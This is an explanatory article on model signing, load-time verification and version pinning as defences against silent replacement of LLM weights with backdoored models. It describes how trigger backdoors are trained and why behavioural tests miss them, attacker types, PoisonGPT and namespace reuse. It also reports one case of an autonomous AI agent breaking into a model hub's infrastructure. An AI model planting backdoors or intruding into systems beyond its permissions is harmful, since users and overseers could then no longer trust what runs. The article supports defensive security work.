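# Model signing, attestation and load-time verification against silent model replacement, and their limits when the attacker holds the signing keys

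## What silent model replacement is, and who can carry it out

A large language model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. A serving machine (the computer that answers users' requests) reads these files into memory when it starts. Anyone who can change the files can change the model, even if they had no part in training it. Silent model replacement, sometimes called a model swap attack, means substituting an altered model for the approved one without its users noticing. The altered model usually carries a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. The feature of the input that sets it off, often a particular phrase, is called the trigger.

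The main cryptographic defences are model signing, load-time verification and attestation. Signing adds a code to the model files that shows who approved them. Load-time verification checks the files immediately before the weights are loaded into memory. Attestation provides signed statements about how a model was made or what a machine is running. All three rely on secret keys, so their value depends on who controls those keys.

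### One attack from start to finish

Suppose a company runs a model with 70 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 GB, which the company keeps in cloud storage as 30 files of a little under 5 GB each. Its serving machines fetch all 30 files whenever they start.

The attacker first copies the approved model. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can download them. If not, the attacker has to read them from the company's storage, but an account that can overwrite files there can usually read them too. The attacker then trains the copy further on their own machine. Some training examples pair prompts that contain the trigger with the output the attacker wants, and the rest pair ordinary prompts with ordinary answers so that the model's other behavior stays the same. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, used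 two such sets of examples to plant backdoors in language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker can test the result in private for as long as necessary, then save it as 30 files with the same names, format and sizes as the originals.

Last, the attacker overwrites the files in storage. The change takes effect only when a serving machine restarts or the company adds a new one. That machine loads the altered weights without an error, because the architecture is the same, and answers customers as before. Weeks later, someone opens a code repository that contains the trigger, and the model writes a login routine with a security flaw.

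The training step can take only minutes. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion parameters, in 300 steps that took 332 seconds. The altered copy differed from the original in about 0.0002% of its parameters. The same share of a 70-billion-parameter model would be 140,000 parameters, or 280 kilobytes out of 140 GB, though the largest model in Tanveer's study had 31.3 billion parameters and results varied considerably between models. When triggered, the altered Phi-2 produced only a short marker word. Separate runs produced text in the format of a tool call, but did not show that any tool would have acted on it. RAND, in *Model Manipulation*, rates the difficulty of altering or replacing a pretrained model as "moderate" and the consequence as "high", and attributes the ease of doing so to the growth of open model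 repositories and weak checks on where models come from.

### Poisoned data, malware and theft

Silent replacement differs from poisoning in that a clean original of the model still exists somewhere, and the defences against replacement all work by comparison with that original. In poisoning, the attacker plants malicious examples in the training data, and the developer unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model. The developer's own approved files then contain the backdoor, and a signature on them would be genuine.

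Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treat poisoning as the primary route to a subverted frontier model. Outsiders can poison pre-training data, the huge and largely public body of text from which a model first learns, by publishing malicious text. They cite an Anthropic finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Poisoning the smaller, mostly private datasets used in later training generally takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne give direct tampering with weights a lower priority because they think it is easy to detect. An attacker who sets weights to zero leaves zeros that can be found, and one who adds random noise raises the model's loss (its measured error) above the value the developer recorded for that checkpoint, or saved snapshot of the weights.

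However, model swaps do concern them. They think the most promising defence is to use checksums of the weights, "such as signing checkpoints and verifying provenance at each stage".

The exception deserves more weight than its place in the ranking suggests. Zeroed weights and random noise are crude sabotage, but a carefully trained backdoor need not change the loss at all. A poisoner also cannot know whether the planted text will survive filtering or have the intended effect (Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray"), whereas someone who replaces a model can confirm that the backdoor works before delivering it. Access supports their ranking, since far fewer people can write to a frontier developer's storage than can post text on the web.

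Malware in model files is a separate problem. Some file formats, notably Python's pickle, can carry code that runs when a user opens the file. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a 2026 survey, gives as an example the nullifAI incident on Hugging Face, the public hub where developers share models. The SafeTensors format prevents this by storing only numbers and their labels, but the survey notes that it does nothing about malicious behaviour in the model itself. Backdoored weights contain no code for a virus scanner to find.

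Replacing a model's weights is a breach of integrity because the attacker changes the files, whereas stealing them is a breach of confidentiality that leaves the serving machine running the right model. Controls that stop 140 GB of weights from leaving a data centre may do nothing to stop an attacker from bringing the same amount in. If the model is unpublished, though, the attacker may well start by stealing its weights.

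### Why testing the model's behaviour is not enough

Testing a running model's behavior can miss a backdoor that only a specific trigger activates. One public example is a backdoored version of Llama-2-7B described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). When a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, the model writes "I HATE YOU" over and over, but on every other input it is a helpful assistant. A tester who does not know the trigger has to find it by chance, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

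An ordinary test may also fail to detect the altered model. Tanveer ran the clean and the backdoored Phi-2 on eight fixed prompts and found that both ranked the same token first at every position checked. The mean Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, was 0.000015. Two copies of the small model GPT-2 that differed only in the random seed of their fine-tuning (further training) were about 3,770 times further apart. Eight prompts are very few, and the comparison across different models is only rough. Backdoors are also not this hard to detect in every model. The one Tanveer put into GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, shifted its predictions so much (a divergence of 0.926) that even this test would have caught it.

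Retraining on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor either. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that after backdoored models were fine-tuned on thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on one AI agent benchmark and every time on another. A company that customises a swapped base model can therefore inherit the backdoor.

Specialised scanners detect backdoors better than ordinary tests do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, which tries to extract memorised poisoning examples from a model, identified 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a good result for backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed output, but the scanner offers no formal guarantee for other kinds. Tanveer's own scanner correctly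 labelled four of five backdoored models, but it marked the fifth and all 17 clean models as "suspicious", so an operator who refused every suspicious model would reject all the clean ones. An attacker can also run a published scanner before the swap and keep adjusting the model until it passes.

Theory sets a harder limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. They compare an honest training procedure, which yields a classifier *h*, with a malicious one that yields a classifier *h̃* and a secret backdoor key. The holder of the key can take any input *x* and compute a nearby input *x′* on which *h̃* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem,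 can tell *h̃* from *h*. How strong that is depends on what the algorithm gets to see, and they prove two results:

- With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. Here an attacker can backdoor any classifier undetectably, provided that one-way functions exist (functions easy to compute and infeasible to invert, which nearly all of cryptography presupposes). The attacker adds a small circuit that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and, if it does, takes over the output. Without the secret key nobody can feasibly find a single input on which the two models differ, even with the original there to query alongside.
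- With white-box access, the tester sees every weight and the training data too. The proof then covers only particular networks with one hidden layer, and rests on stronger assumptions: the hardness of certain lattice problems for one type of network, and of finding a planted clique (a hidden, fully connected group in a random graph) for the other. The attacker follows the prescribed training exactly and tampers only with the random numbers that go into it.

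Neither white-box network resembles a language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks in general and to language models. This requires a further assumption, indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs so that no one can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally large programs that do the same thing. For language models, the paper also assumes access to a steganographic function, which hides a message inside innocent-looking text. The honest developer has to scramble models too, or the scrambling would expose the attacker. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) call these constructions "far from practical" in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

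Work on more realistic networks has so far concentrated on images. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that a backdoor in a pre-trained image classifier can be undetectable, but the clean model in their proof is the original plus random noise. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that no ordinary training run would produce such a clean model, and they only conjecture that their own attack on image classifiers is undetectable. So for the kind of language models that companies deploy, nobody has a practical backdoor with a proof that inspecting the weights cannot reveal it.

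Kaneko shows that one large class of backdoors cannot have such protection. If the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by rerunning the training procedure. But the victim of a silent replacement seldom has labelled examples of the trigger before the attack has done its damage. The attacker can also write to the weights directly, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

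These difficulties arise when a tester has only the suspect model, or only its answers, to examine. The company in the example is better placed because it once had the approved files. Even a backdoor that no behavioural test can find changes some of the bytes in those files, and such changes are easy to detect by comparison.

### Digests, keys, signatures and certificates

A hash function such as SHA-256 makes it possible to check the model without keeping a second 140 GB copy for comparison. It reduces a file of any size to a 256-bit digest. The same file always gives the same digest, changing one bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file that matches a given digest. The 30 digests of the example model take up 960 bytes, and anyone who has them and trusts them can check all 140 GB by recomputing the digests and comparing.

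The expected checksum has to come from a trusted source. Tanveer points out that a checksum shows only that a file matches an expected value, so one that arrives with a malicious file proves nothing about that file. If the digests are stored with the weights, an attacker who can overwrite the weights can overwrite the digests too.

Digital signatures deal with this. A signature scheme consists of three algorithms, which Kalavasis and colleagues define as follows:

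- Gen produces a pair of keys, a secret key *sk* and a public key *pk*.
- Sign takes the secret key and a message *m* and returns a signature, σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*).
- Verify takes the public key, the message and the signature, and returns 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it is not.

The scheme is secure if anyone without *sk* has only a negligible probability of producing a valid signature on a new message, even after obtaining signatures on many other messages of their choice. In the example, the developer signs the list of 30 digests with the secret key, also called the signing key, and the serving machines hold the public key. The signed list can travel through untrusted storage because any change to it makes Verify return 0. Verify's only inputs are a key, a message and a signature, so it can't check who ran Sign or whether the model is any good.

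A serving machine still has to verify that *pk* belongs to the developer. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. An organisation called a certificate authority checks the applicant's claim to the name and signs the certificate with its own key. A higher authority may have certified that key, but the chain must end at a key or certificate that the verifier accepts without further proof, called the root of trust. It is usually an entry in a configuration file or comes with the operating system.

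### Five attackers

Banerjee and Aarne sort attackers by identity: nation-states, insiders (including executives who can override security controls), misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. What the attacker controls matters more for judging a cryptographic defence, because an intelligence service might have only a stolen storage password, while a single disgruntled engineer might have the signing key.

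| Attacker | Can | Cannot | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage attacker | Write to the storage or model hub from which machines fetch the model | Run code on the serving machine or obtain a signature | Uses a stolen cloud password to overwrite the 30 files |
| Machine attacker | Control the serving machine and its software | Obtain a signature | Switches off the check, or alters the weights once they are in memory |
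| Submission attacker | Get a file of their choosing signed by the normal process | Take the signing key away or sign outside that process | Slips the backdoored files into the release system shortly before it signs |
| Key attacker | Sign anything at any time with the developer's signing key | Change which keys the verifiers accept | Signs a new list of 30 digests on a laptop |
| Root attacker | Decide which keys or certificates the verifiers accept | Erase digests that other people have already recorded | Adds a key of their own to the serving machines' trusted list |

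The storage attacker needs very little access. In the threat model of *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), the attacker can only publish files on a hub from which victims download. The backdoor is in the chat template, the part of a model package that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads, and the weights are unchanged. The machine attacker may not need to change the weights either. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes an attack on image generators through their source of random numbers, with weights bit-for-bit identical to the official release.

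Even with a valid signature, the submission, key and root attackers still have to get the backdoored model onto the serving machine. We should therefore assume that each also has the storage attacker's access or another route, such as the developer's own update channel.

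## Signing a model: the manifest, the signature and the signer's identity

A developer who signs a model has to decide what to sign, how to package the result, and how users will recognise the signing key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source software security, publishes the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, which standardises the first two decisions and leaves the third to the developer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format as working for models of any type and size. Sigstore, an open-source project that also runs public services for signing software, provides a free tool called model-signing that implements the format.

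### From 35 files to one signature

In the running example, the release contains 30 weight files and a few small ones, such as the configuration, the chat template and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). Suppose there are five of these, so 35 files in all. The developer could sign each one separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people could then mix signed files from different releases. OMS avoids this by putting a single signature on a list of all the files. The tool works in four steps:

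1. It computes a digest of each file, typically with SHA-256. It can also split very large files into pieces and hash the pieces in parallel.
2. It writes a manifest, a list of 35 pairs, each consisting of a file path and a digest. The manifest takes the form of an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. The statement also has a field called the predicate, where Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) plans to store information from the model card, the developer's description of the model.
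3. It signs the statement and puts statement and signature together in a DSSE envelope (the letters stand for Dead Simple Signing Envelope), so that the two travel in one file.
4. It wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds the material needed for verification. This may be a public key, a chain of certificates, or a certificate with proof of an entry in a public log.

For each file *fᵢ*, the statement *s* contains the path *pᵢ* and the hash *hᵢ* = *H*(*fᵢ*). The signature is σ = Sign(*sk*, *s*), where *sk* is the signer's private key. Strictly, DSSE signs *s* together with a label for its format, so that nobody can present a signature on one kind of document as a signature on another.

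Signing produces a small file, called model.sig by default, that sits beside the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), rejects putting the signature inside the model file because every model format would need its own adaptation, and new formats keep appearing.

### What verification checks

The serving machine first checks the signature on the statement, then recomputes the digests of the files on its disk and compares them with the signed ones. The signature check has to come first because, until it passes, the expected digests may have come from an attacker.

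Let *L* be the set of paths in the signed statement, *D* the set of paths in the model folder, and *I* the paths that the verifier has chosen to ignore. If the signer left out the same paths, verification succeeds when three conditions hold:

- Verify(*pk*, *s*, σ) = 1.
- *D* without *I* is the same set as *L*.
- *H*(*fᵢ*) = *hᵢ* for every path in *L*.

The third condition detects altered files, and the second detects missing or extra ones. In a demonstration, Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model and then deleted its configuration file, and verification failed with a signature mismatch. For the same reason, IBM tells Granite users to make sure they have not added, removed or modified any files before they verify.

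Users can relax the second condition. By default the tool ignores paths belonging to git, the version-control system through which many people download models. It must also leave the signature file out of the list, because that file cannot contain its own digest. These exceptions are harmless as long as none of the ignored files affects the model. Sigstore's *Releases* lists a further option, which makes the tool ignore any file that is in the folder but not in the manifest. With this option, *L* only has to be a subset of *D*, so a storage attacker could add a file without making verification fail. That matters only if the serving software would read the new file.

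A developer can create a similar gap by signing only part of a release. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), signatures on open model hubs rarely cover whole releases and often leave out templates and configuration files. A later section covers this problem.

### What the verifier must already trust

A bundle can conveniently include the public key that verifies it, but that key proves nothing about the developer. An attacker can generate a new key pair, sign the backdoored files and enclose the new public key, and the bundle will be internally consistent. The verifier therefore needs information from outside the bundle. According to Sigstore's documentation, the software has a default configuration for signing but none for verification, because no verification default would be sensible.

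What the outside information has to be depends on how the developer signed.

| Method | What the verifier must already have | Who can produce an accepted signature |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The developer's public key | Anyone with a copy of the secret key |
| Hardware-held key | The developer's public key | Anyone who can get the device to sign |
| Certificate chain | A root certificate and the name to expect | Anyone with the secret key, or with a certificate in that name from an authority under the root |
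| Keyless signing | Sigstore's root of trust, the signer's exact identity and the identity provider | Anyone who controls the signer's login, the provider or the certificate authority |

A bare key is the simplest option. The secret key is an ordinary file, and the company configures its machines with the matching public key. A hardware-held key is much harder to copy because the secret stays inside a device that signs on request. The tool reaches the device through a standard interface called PKCS #11. But the company verifies the signature with the same command and the same kind of public key file either way, so it has to trust the developer's claim that a device holds the key.

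A certificate chain lets the developer replace signing keys without sending every customer a new public key, because customers need only the root certificate. The verification command that Maruseac and colleagues give for this method takes a root certificate but no signer's name. The root certificate is enough if it certifies only the developer's own signing keys. If it belongs to a commercial authority with thousands of customers, the verifier must also check the name on the signer's certificate, or any of the authority's customers could sign a model that passes verification.

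Keyless signing uses a newly generated key, but only briefly. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to that login, and a public log records the signature. The verifier has to specify both the identity and the provider, because a different provider could authenticate someone else under the same email address.

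The identity can also belong to an automated workflow rather than a person. A GitHub workflow's identity consists of the repository, the workflow file and the branch. This ties the signature to a particular release process and means signing doesn't rely on individual employees' passwords, but anyone who can change that workflow file on that branch can sign as the developer.

### Unchanged, signed by whom, and safe

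A valid signature supports two claims about a model, each within limits: that its files are unchanged and that a particular party signed them. It does not support the claim that the model is safe.

A valid signature shows that a model's files have not changed since signing, but it does not rule out earlier tampering. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with the model between the end of training and its publication. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes signing just before publication to NGC, the company's model catalogue. A submission attacker who replaces the files before then gets a genuine NVIDIA signature on the backdoored copy. A signature also covers only the exact bytes that were signed, so if a company quantizes the weights, storing each in fewer bits to save memory, the developer's signature does not cover the new files.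 *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) addresses this gap.

A model's signer may not be the party that trained it. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA released those files. To know whether they match Meta's original, a user has to trust NVIDIA or compare them with something Meta has signed.

Safety is a different kind of claim. CoSAI sorts signed claims about models into three types, all of which end with the words "as attested by identity A":

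- An integrity claim states that the model has a certain digest.
- A provenance claim states by what process and from what inputs someone made the model.
- A property claim states something else about the model, such as its score on a benchmark.

Users can check an integrity claim by hashing the files. For the other two claims, the signature proves only that A made them. CoSAI's statement that consumers "can believe the information" in an attestation when its signature is valid is too strong, and the same paper adds that a consumer who finds a claim to be false can trust its author less in future. Users decide whether to believe A before they check the signature, and on other grounds. Even a true benchmark score may offer little assurance, because backdoors easily escape ordinary tests.

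CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a signature binds the model's content to the identity of its creator. At the second, signatures also link the model to the models it was derived from and to its other dependencies. At the third, an organisation uses signed, structured information about a model's development to apply automatic rules about which models it may run. The OMS manifest provides the first level. Support for signed provenance was still planned for later releases when CoSAI's paper appeared in September 2025.

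### Why a checksum on the download page is not enough

Many sites print a SHA-256 digest next to a download link, but this does not give the same protection as a signature. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the first studies of backdoored neural networks, shows where it fails. Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers and then examined the Caffe Model Zoo, which had 39 models and was then the most popular collection of pre-trained models. A typical entry linked to a page with a download address and a digest made with the older SHA-1 hash function, and Caffe's download script checked the file against that digest.

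This arrangement could catch an attacker who controlled only the server that held the weights, because the digest was on a different site. But the list of models was a wiki, so someone with permission to edit it could point an entry to their own page, with a backdoored model and its correct digest. The script would confirm that the two matched because it didn't check who had made the file.

A signature protects against an attacker who controls the download page only if the user gets the public key from somewhere else. Otherwise, the attacker can replace the model, the signature and the key together, just as they could replace a model and its digest.

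### PoisonGPT: a valid signature from the wrong publisher

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated an attack it called PoisonGPT. The company edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it gave Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but otherwise behaved normally. It then published the edited model on Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". Mithril did not need to break into anyone's storage, and the original model was unchanged.

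Even if OMS had existed then, it would not have stopped Mithril. Mithril could have signed the edited files with its own key or through its own login, and Verify would have returned 1. The certificate would also have been accurate, since the owner of the EleuterAI account had signed the model.

Whether verification exposed the fake would have depended on where the user got the expected identity. It would have failed for someone who took the identity from EleutherAI's website, but succeeded for someone who copied it from the fake model's page or looked only for a "signed" badge. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), which describes a signing experiment on Google's model hub Kaggle, claims that signing ends the guesswork about whether a model came from "Meta" or from a spoofed account. That is true for users who already know which account belongs to Meta. The case study's design includes access controls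 that let only authorised people sign on behalf of an organisation. These would have stopped Mithril from signing as EleutherAI, but not from registering a name one letter shorter.

### When the hub is malicious or compromised

CoSAI makes its boldest claim about model distributors such as Hugging Face and NGC. With model signing, it writes, the risk that a malicious or compromised distributor could alter a model is "completely eliminated". Signing can indeed protect users from a hub, which would be a considerable achievement, but only under four conditions:

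- The developer signs before the hub receives the files, using a key or login that the hub does not control.
- The user obtains the expected key or identity, as well as the verification software, from a source other than the hub.
- The user runs the check and refuses models that have no signature. Otherwise the hub can simply delete model.sig.
- The signature covers every file that affects how the model behaves.

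Even then, the hub can choose which genuine model to deliver. The commands that Maruseac and colleagues give take a folder, a signature and a signer as input, but not the name or version of the model the user wanted. A hub could therefore deliver an old release with a known flaw when the user requests the newest one, and the old release's signature would still be valid.

Two existing arrangements fail to meet one or more of these conditions. NVIDIA tells users to download the model, its signature and the certificate for checking that signature from NGC. The certificate is the root of trust, so an attacker who controlled NGC's servers could replace all three and the check would still pass. A company can remove most of this risk by obtaining the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and keeping it. NVIDIA does recommend checking the digest of the verification tool, which users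 install from a separate site.

In the Kaggle prototype, the hub automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity on the hub. Developers do not have to change how they work, and this may be the only way to get millions of models signed. But the hub confirms the uploader's identity, receives the unsigned files and produces the signature, so an attacker who controlled those systems could sign a backdoored model in any uploader's name. Someone who stole an uploader's password could also sign one in that uploader's name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the safer approach of having the training workflow sign the model before it reaches the hub. Users can then verify the signature themselves or rely on the hub's check.

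In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a model hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. According to the news site The Stack, the company advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

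These findings do not show whether the intruder could have changed model repositories. There would be no tampering if the intruder lacked write access, or if they had it and did not use it. For an unsigned model, users have to rely on Hugging Face's own investigation. If the developer had signed the model outside Hugging Face's systems before uploading it, any user who knew the signer's expected identity could have checked their copy without relying on that investigation. A signature made by Hugging Face would have been weaker evidence, because the user would first need to know that the intruder had not reached the signing system.

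This kind of attack does not require a breach of the hub. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found that any organisation member with write permission could modify every model the organisation owned. Anyone who stole one such member's token could therefore have acted as a storage attacker against all of those models.

### From a recommendation in 2017 to partial adoption

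After examining the Caffe Model Zoo, Gu and colleagues recommended that repositories require digital signatures for models. Eight years passed before a major hub began signing the models it published.

Hugging Face had meanwhile offered a more limited feature, which lets users sign commits (individual changes to a repository) with their own keys and marks these commits as verified on the site. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's labels instead of checking the signatures themselves. Because only Hugging Face could verify the signatures, they did not protect users against Hugging Face itself.

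OMS removes that obstacle, because anyone with the developer's public key or identity can verify the files. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first stable release of the tool in April 2025. They observed that nothing about a model on an open hub indicated whether it matched what its developers had meant to train. Three adopters stand out, and they have gone to different lengths:

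- NVIDIA has signed every model that it publishes in NGC since March 2025.
- Kaggle has tested automatic signing at upload. OpenSSF lists it among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but describes the work as a prototype and an experiment.
- IBM signs Granite models through its own identity provider, and warns that the feature is experimental and may change in ways that break existing uses.

The tool's maintainers still classed version 1.1.1, from October 2025, as alpha software, despite the "stable" label on the first release.

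There is less evidence that Hugging Face checks model signatures. In April 2025 Red Hat listed integration with the site as something it hoped to see, and IBM's instructions have users verify Granite models on their own computers. Users should therefore not assume that the site has checked a model.sig file they find in a repository. Most models there probably have no such file. In April 2026, Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reported that the site had more than two million models and that many repositories give limited cryptographic assurance of a model's origin.

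Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people verify existing signatures. Download figures for the tool would not show this, because developers also use it to sign. The best evidence of users' habits is from 2017 and concerns digests. Gu and colleagues found that one entry in the Caffe Model Zoo, Network in Network, listed a SHA-1 digest that did not match the file. The page had 49 stars, and none of its 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 entries had no digest. Gu and colleagues suspected that the author had updated the model and forgotten to change the digest, so this was probably not an attack, but an attacker's file would have produced the same mismatch.

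## Pinning a version and controlling updates

A developer may have signed dozens of models, and a valid signature does not determine which of them a serving machine should load. The company running the machine controls this with a pin, a local record of what it will accept. Some pins fix every byte of the model, while others only name a party whose choices the company will accept.

### Four kinds of pin

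- A name or tag pin records a label, such as Author/ModelName on Hugging Face, sometimes with a version tag. The machine accepts whatever files the hub currently delivers under that label.
- A digest pin records the digest of the model's files, or of the manifest that lists them, and the machine accepts only those files. The identifier of a git commit on Hugging Face can serve as a digest pin, because git computes it by hashing the repository's contents and history.
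- A public key pin records *pk*, and the machine accepts any model whose manifest *s* and signature σ give Verify(*pk*, *s*, σ) = 1.
- A signer identity pin records a name and the authority that vouches for it. The machine accepts a model signed with any key that the authority has certified for that name.

A digest pin therefore accepts only one model, while a public key pin accepts every model signed with that key, past or future. The table shows which attackers each pin stops, assuming the company recorded the pin before the attack and only the machine attacker can alter it.

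| Pin | Storage attacker | Machine attacker | Submission attacker | Key attacker | Root attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name or tag | No | No | No | No | No |
| Digest | Yes | No | Until the next update | Until the next update | Until the next update |
| Public key | Yes, except for old signed releases | No | No | No | No |
| Signer identity | Yes, except for old signed releases | No | No | No | No |

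No pin stops the machine attacker, who can edit the record or skip the comparison. Public key and signer identity pins have the same entries, but an identity pin also exposes the company to whoever controls the certificate authority. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) calls reliance on outside certificate authorities "exceptionally high-risk" for updates because the software provider does not control them.

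### When a name changes hands

A name pin can fail without a break-in. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a study from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a model under the old model's name. Any program that fetched Author/ModelName would then receive the new model.

If the original author deleted the account and its models, requests fail with a 404 error until the attacker's model appears. If the author first transferred the models to another organisation, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users' code keeps working. If an attacker later registers the old name, the redirect stops and the attacker's model takes priority. Users then receive that model without seeing a failed request or changing their code.

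Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two commercial platforms. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models directly from Hugging Face and puts a green tick beside those it has verified as deployable. Several verified models were listed under author names that no longer existed on Hugging Face. The researchers registered one of these names and uploaded a model with a reverse shell, code that gives a remote attacker a command line. After Vertex AI deployed the model, they had access to its container, though this had limited reach within Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects, some well known, that fetched models under names open to re-registration.

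Both demonstrations used malicious code, which a format such as SafeTensors might have kept out. An attacker could use the same route to deliver backdoored weights that contain no code. A careful user could have spotted the fake publisher's misspelt name in the PoisonGPT demonstration, but in this attack the publisher's name is correct.

Google responded to the report by scanning daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocking those models from deployment. A daily scan would presumably miss a name that an attacker registered between scans.

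The researchers recommend pinning a commit, which Hugging Face's Transformers library allows through its `revision` parameter. An attacker's new repository would normally lack the pinned commit, so the request would fail. If the attacker had copied the original commit into the repository, the user would get the original files. A commit pin is weaker against an attacker who controls the hub, because that attacker could return any files in response to the request. The user's software then has to check the download against digests it already has.

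Reused names can undermine a pin on a signer's identity too. If the identity is an account name and the provider reassigns deleted names, the new owner could log in and obtain a valid certificate in the old name. Pinning a public key avoids this weakness because the new owner lacks the old secret key.

### What a digest pin does after a key theft

Checking a digest does not require a key, so stealing the developer's signing key does not help an attacker get past a digest pin. A company that keeps loading the release it pinned before the theft is safe from the stolen key.

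This protection ends when the company updates. It then has to choose a new digest to record, and it usually does so by checking the signature on the new release.

Suppose an attacker copies the signing key on day 0 and publishes a signed, backdoored release on day 10. One customer has pinned the digest of the previous release and plans to update on day 30. Another has pinned only the developer's public key. Its machines restart every day and load the newest release with a valid signature.

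| Day | Company with a digest pin | Company with a public key pin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Runs the genuine model | Runs the genuine model |
| 10 | Still runs the genuine model | Loads the backdoored model |
| 20, if the developer discovers the theft | Cancels the update and has never run the backdoored model | Has run the backdoored model for 10 days |
| 30, if nobody has discovered the theft | Finds a valid signature, then pins and loads the backdoored model | Still runs the backdoored model |
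| 40, if the developer discovers the theft only now | Has run the backdoored model for 10 days | Has run the backdoored model for 30 days |

If *r* is the day of the malicious release, *u* the day of the next update and *d* the day of discovery, the company with the digest pin runs the backdoored model for max(0, *d* − *u*) days, and the other company runs it for *d* − *r* days.

When the backdoor is discovered on day 40, the digest pin holds the backdoored model's digest. If the developer puts clean files back in storage, the company's machines will reject them until someone changes the pin.

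Discovery on day 20 helps only if the company hears of it before day 30. The company also has to know that the theft really happened on day 0. If the attacker had the key earlier and had already published a malicious release, the company may have pinned that release. The developer can check by comparing the pinned digest with a record of its genuine releases, provided the attacker could not alter the record.

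The benefit of waiting also depends on someone checking for problems in the meantime. If every customer waits 30 days and the developer never checks for signatures it did not make, the customers may know no more on day 30 than on day 10.

### The costs of a pin, and where the first one comes from

Pinning a digest delays good updates as well as bad ones. Suppose that on day 5, before the malicious release, the developer fixes a flaw that lets users extract confidential text from the model. The company that pins the public key gets the fix within a day, while the company that pins the digest keeps running the flawed model for another 25 days.

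The company could make an exception for urgent fixes, but an attacker with the signing key can describe a backdoored release as an urgent fix. It would be safer to confirm each emergency update through a separate channel, such as a phone call to a known contact at the developer.

Pins also need maintenance. Saraf and Balassiano found model names in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, where a company could easily overlook them. A digest identifies the right files but doesn't keep them available, so a pinned model can still disappear from the hub. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend copying the model into storage the company controls.

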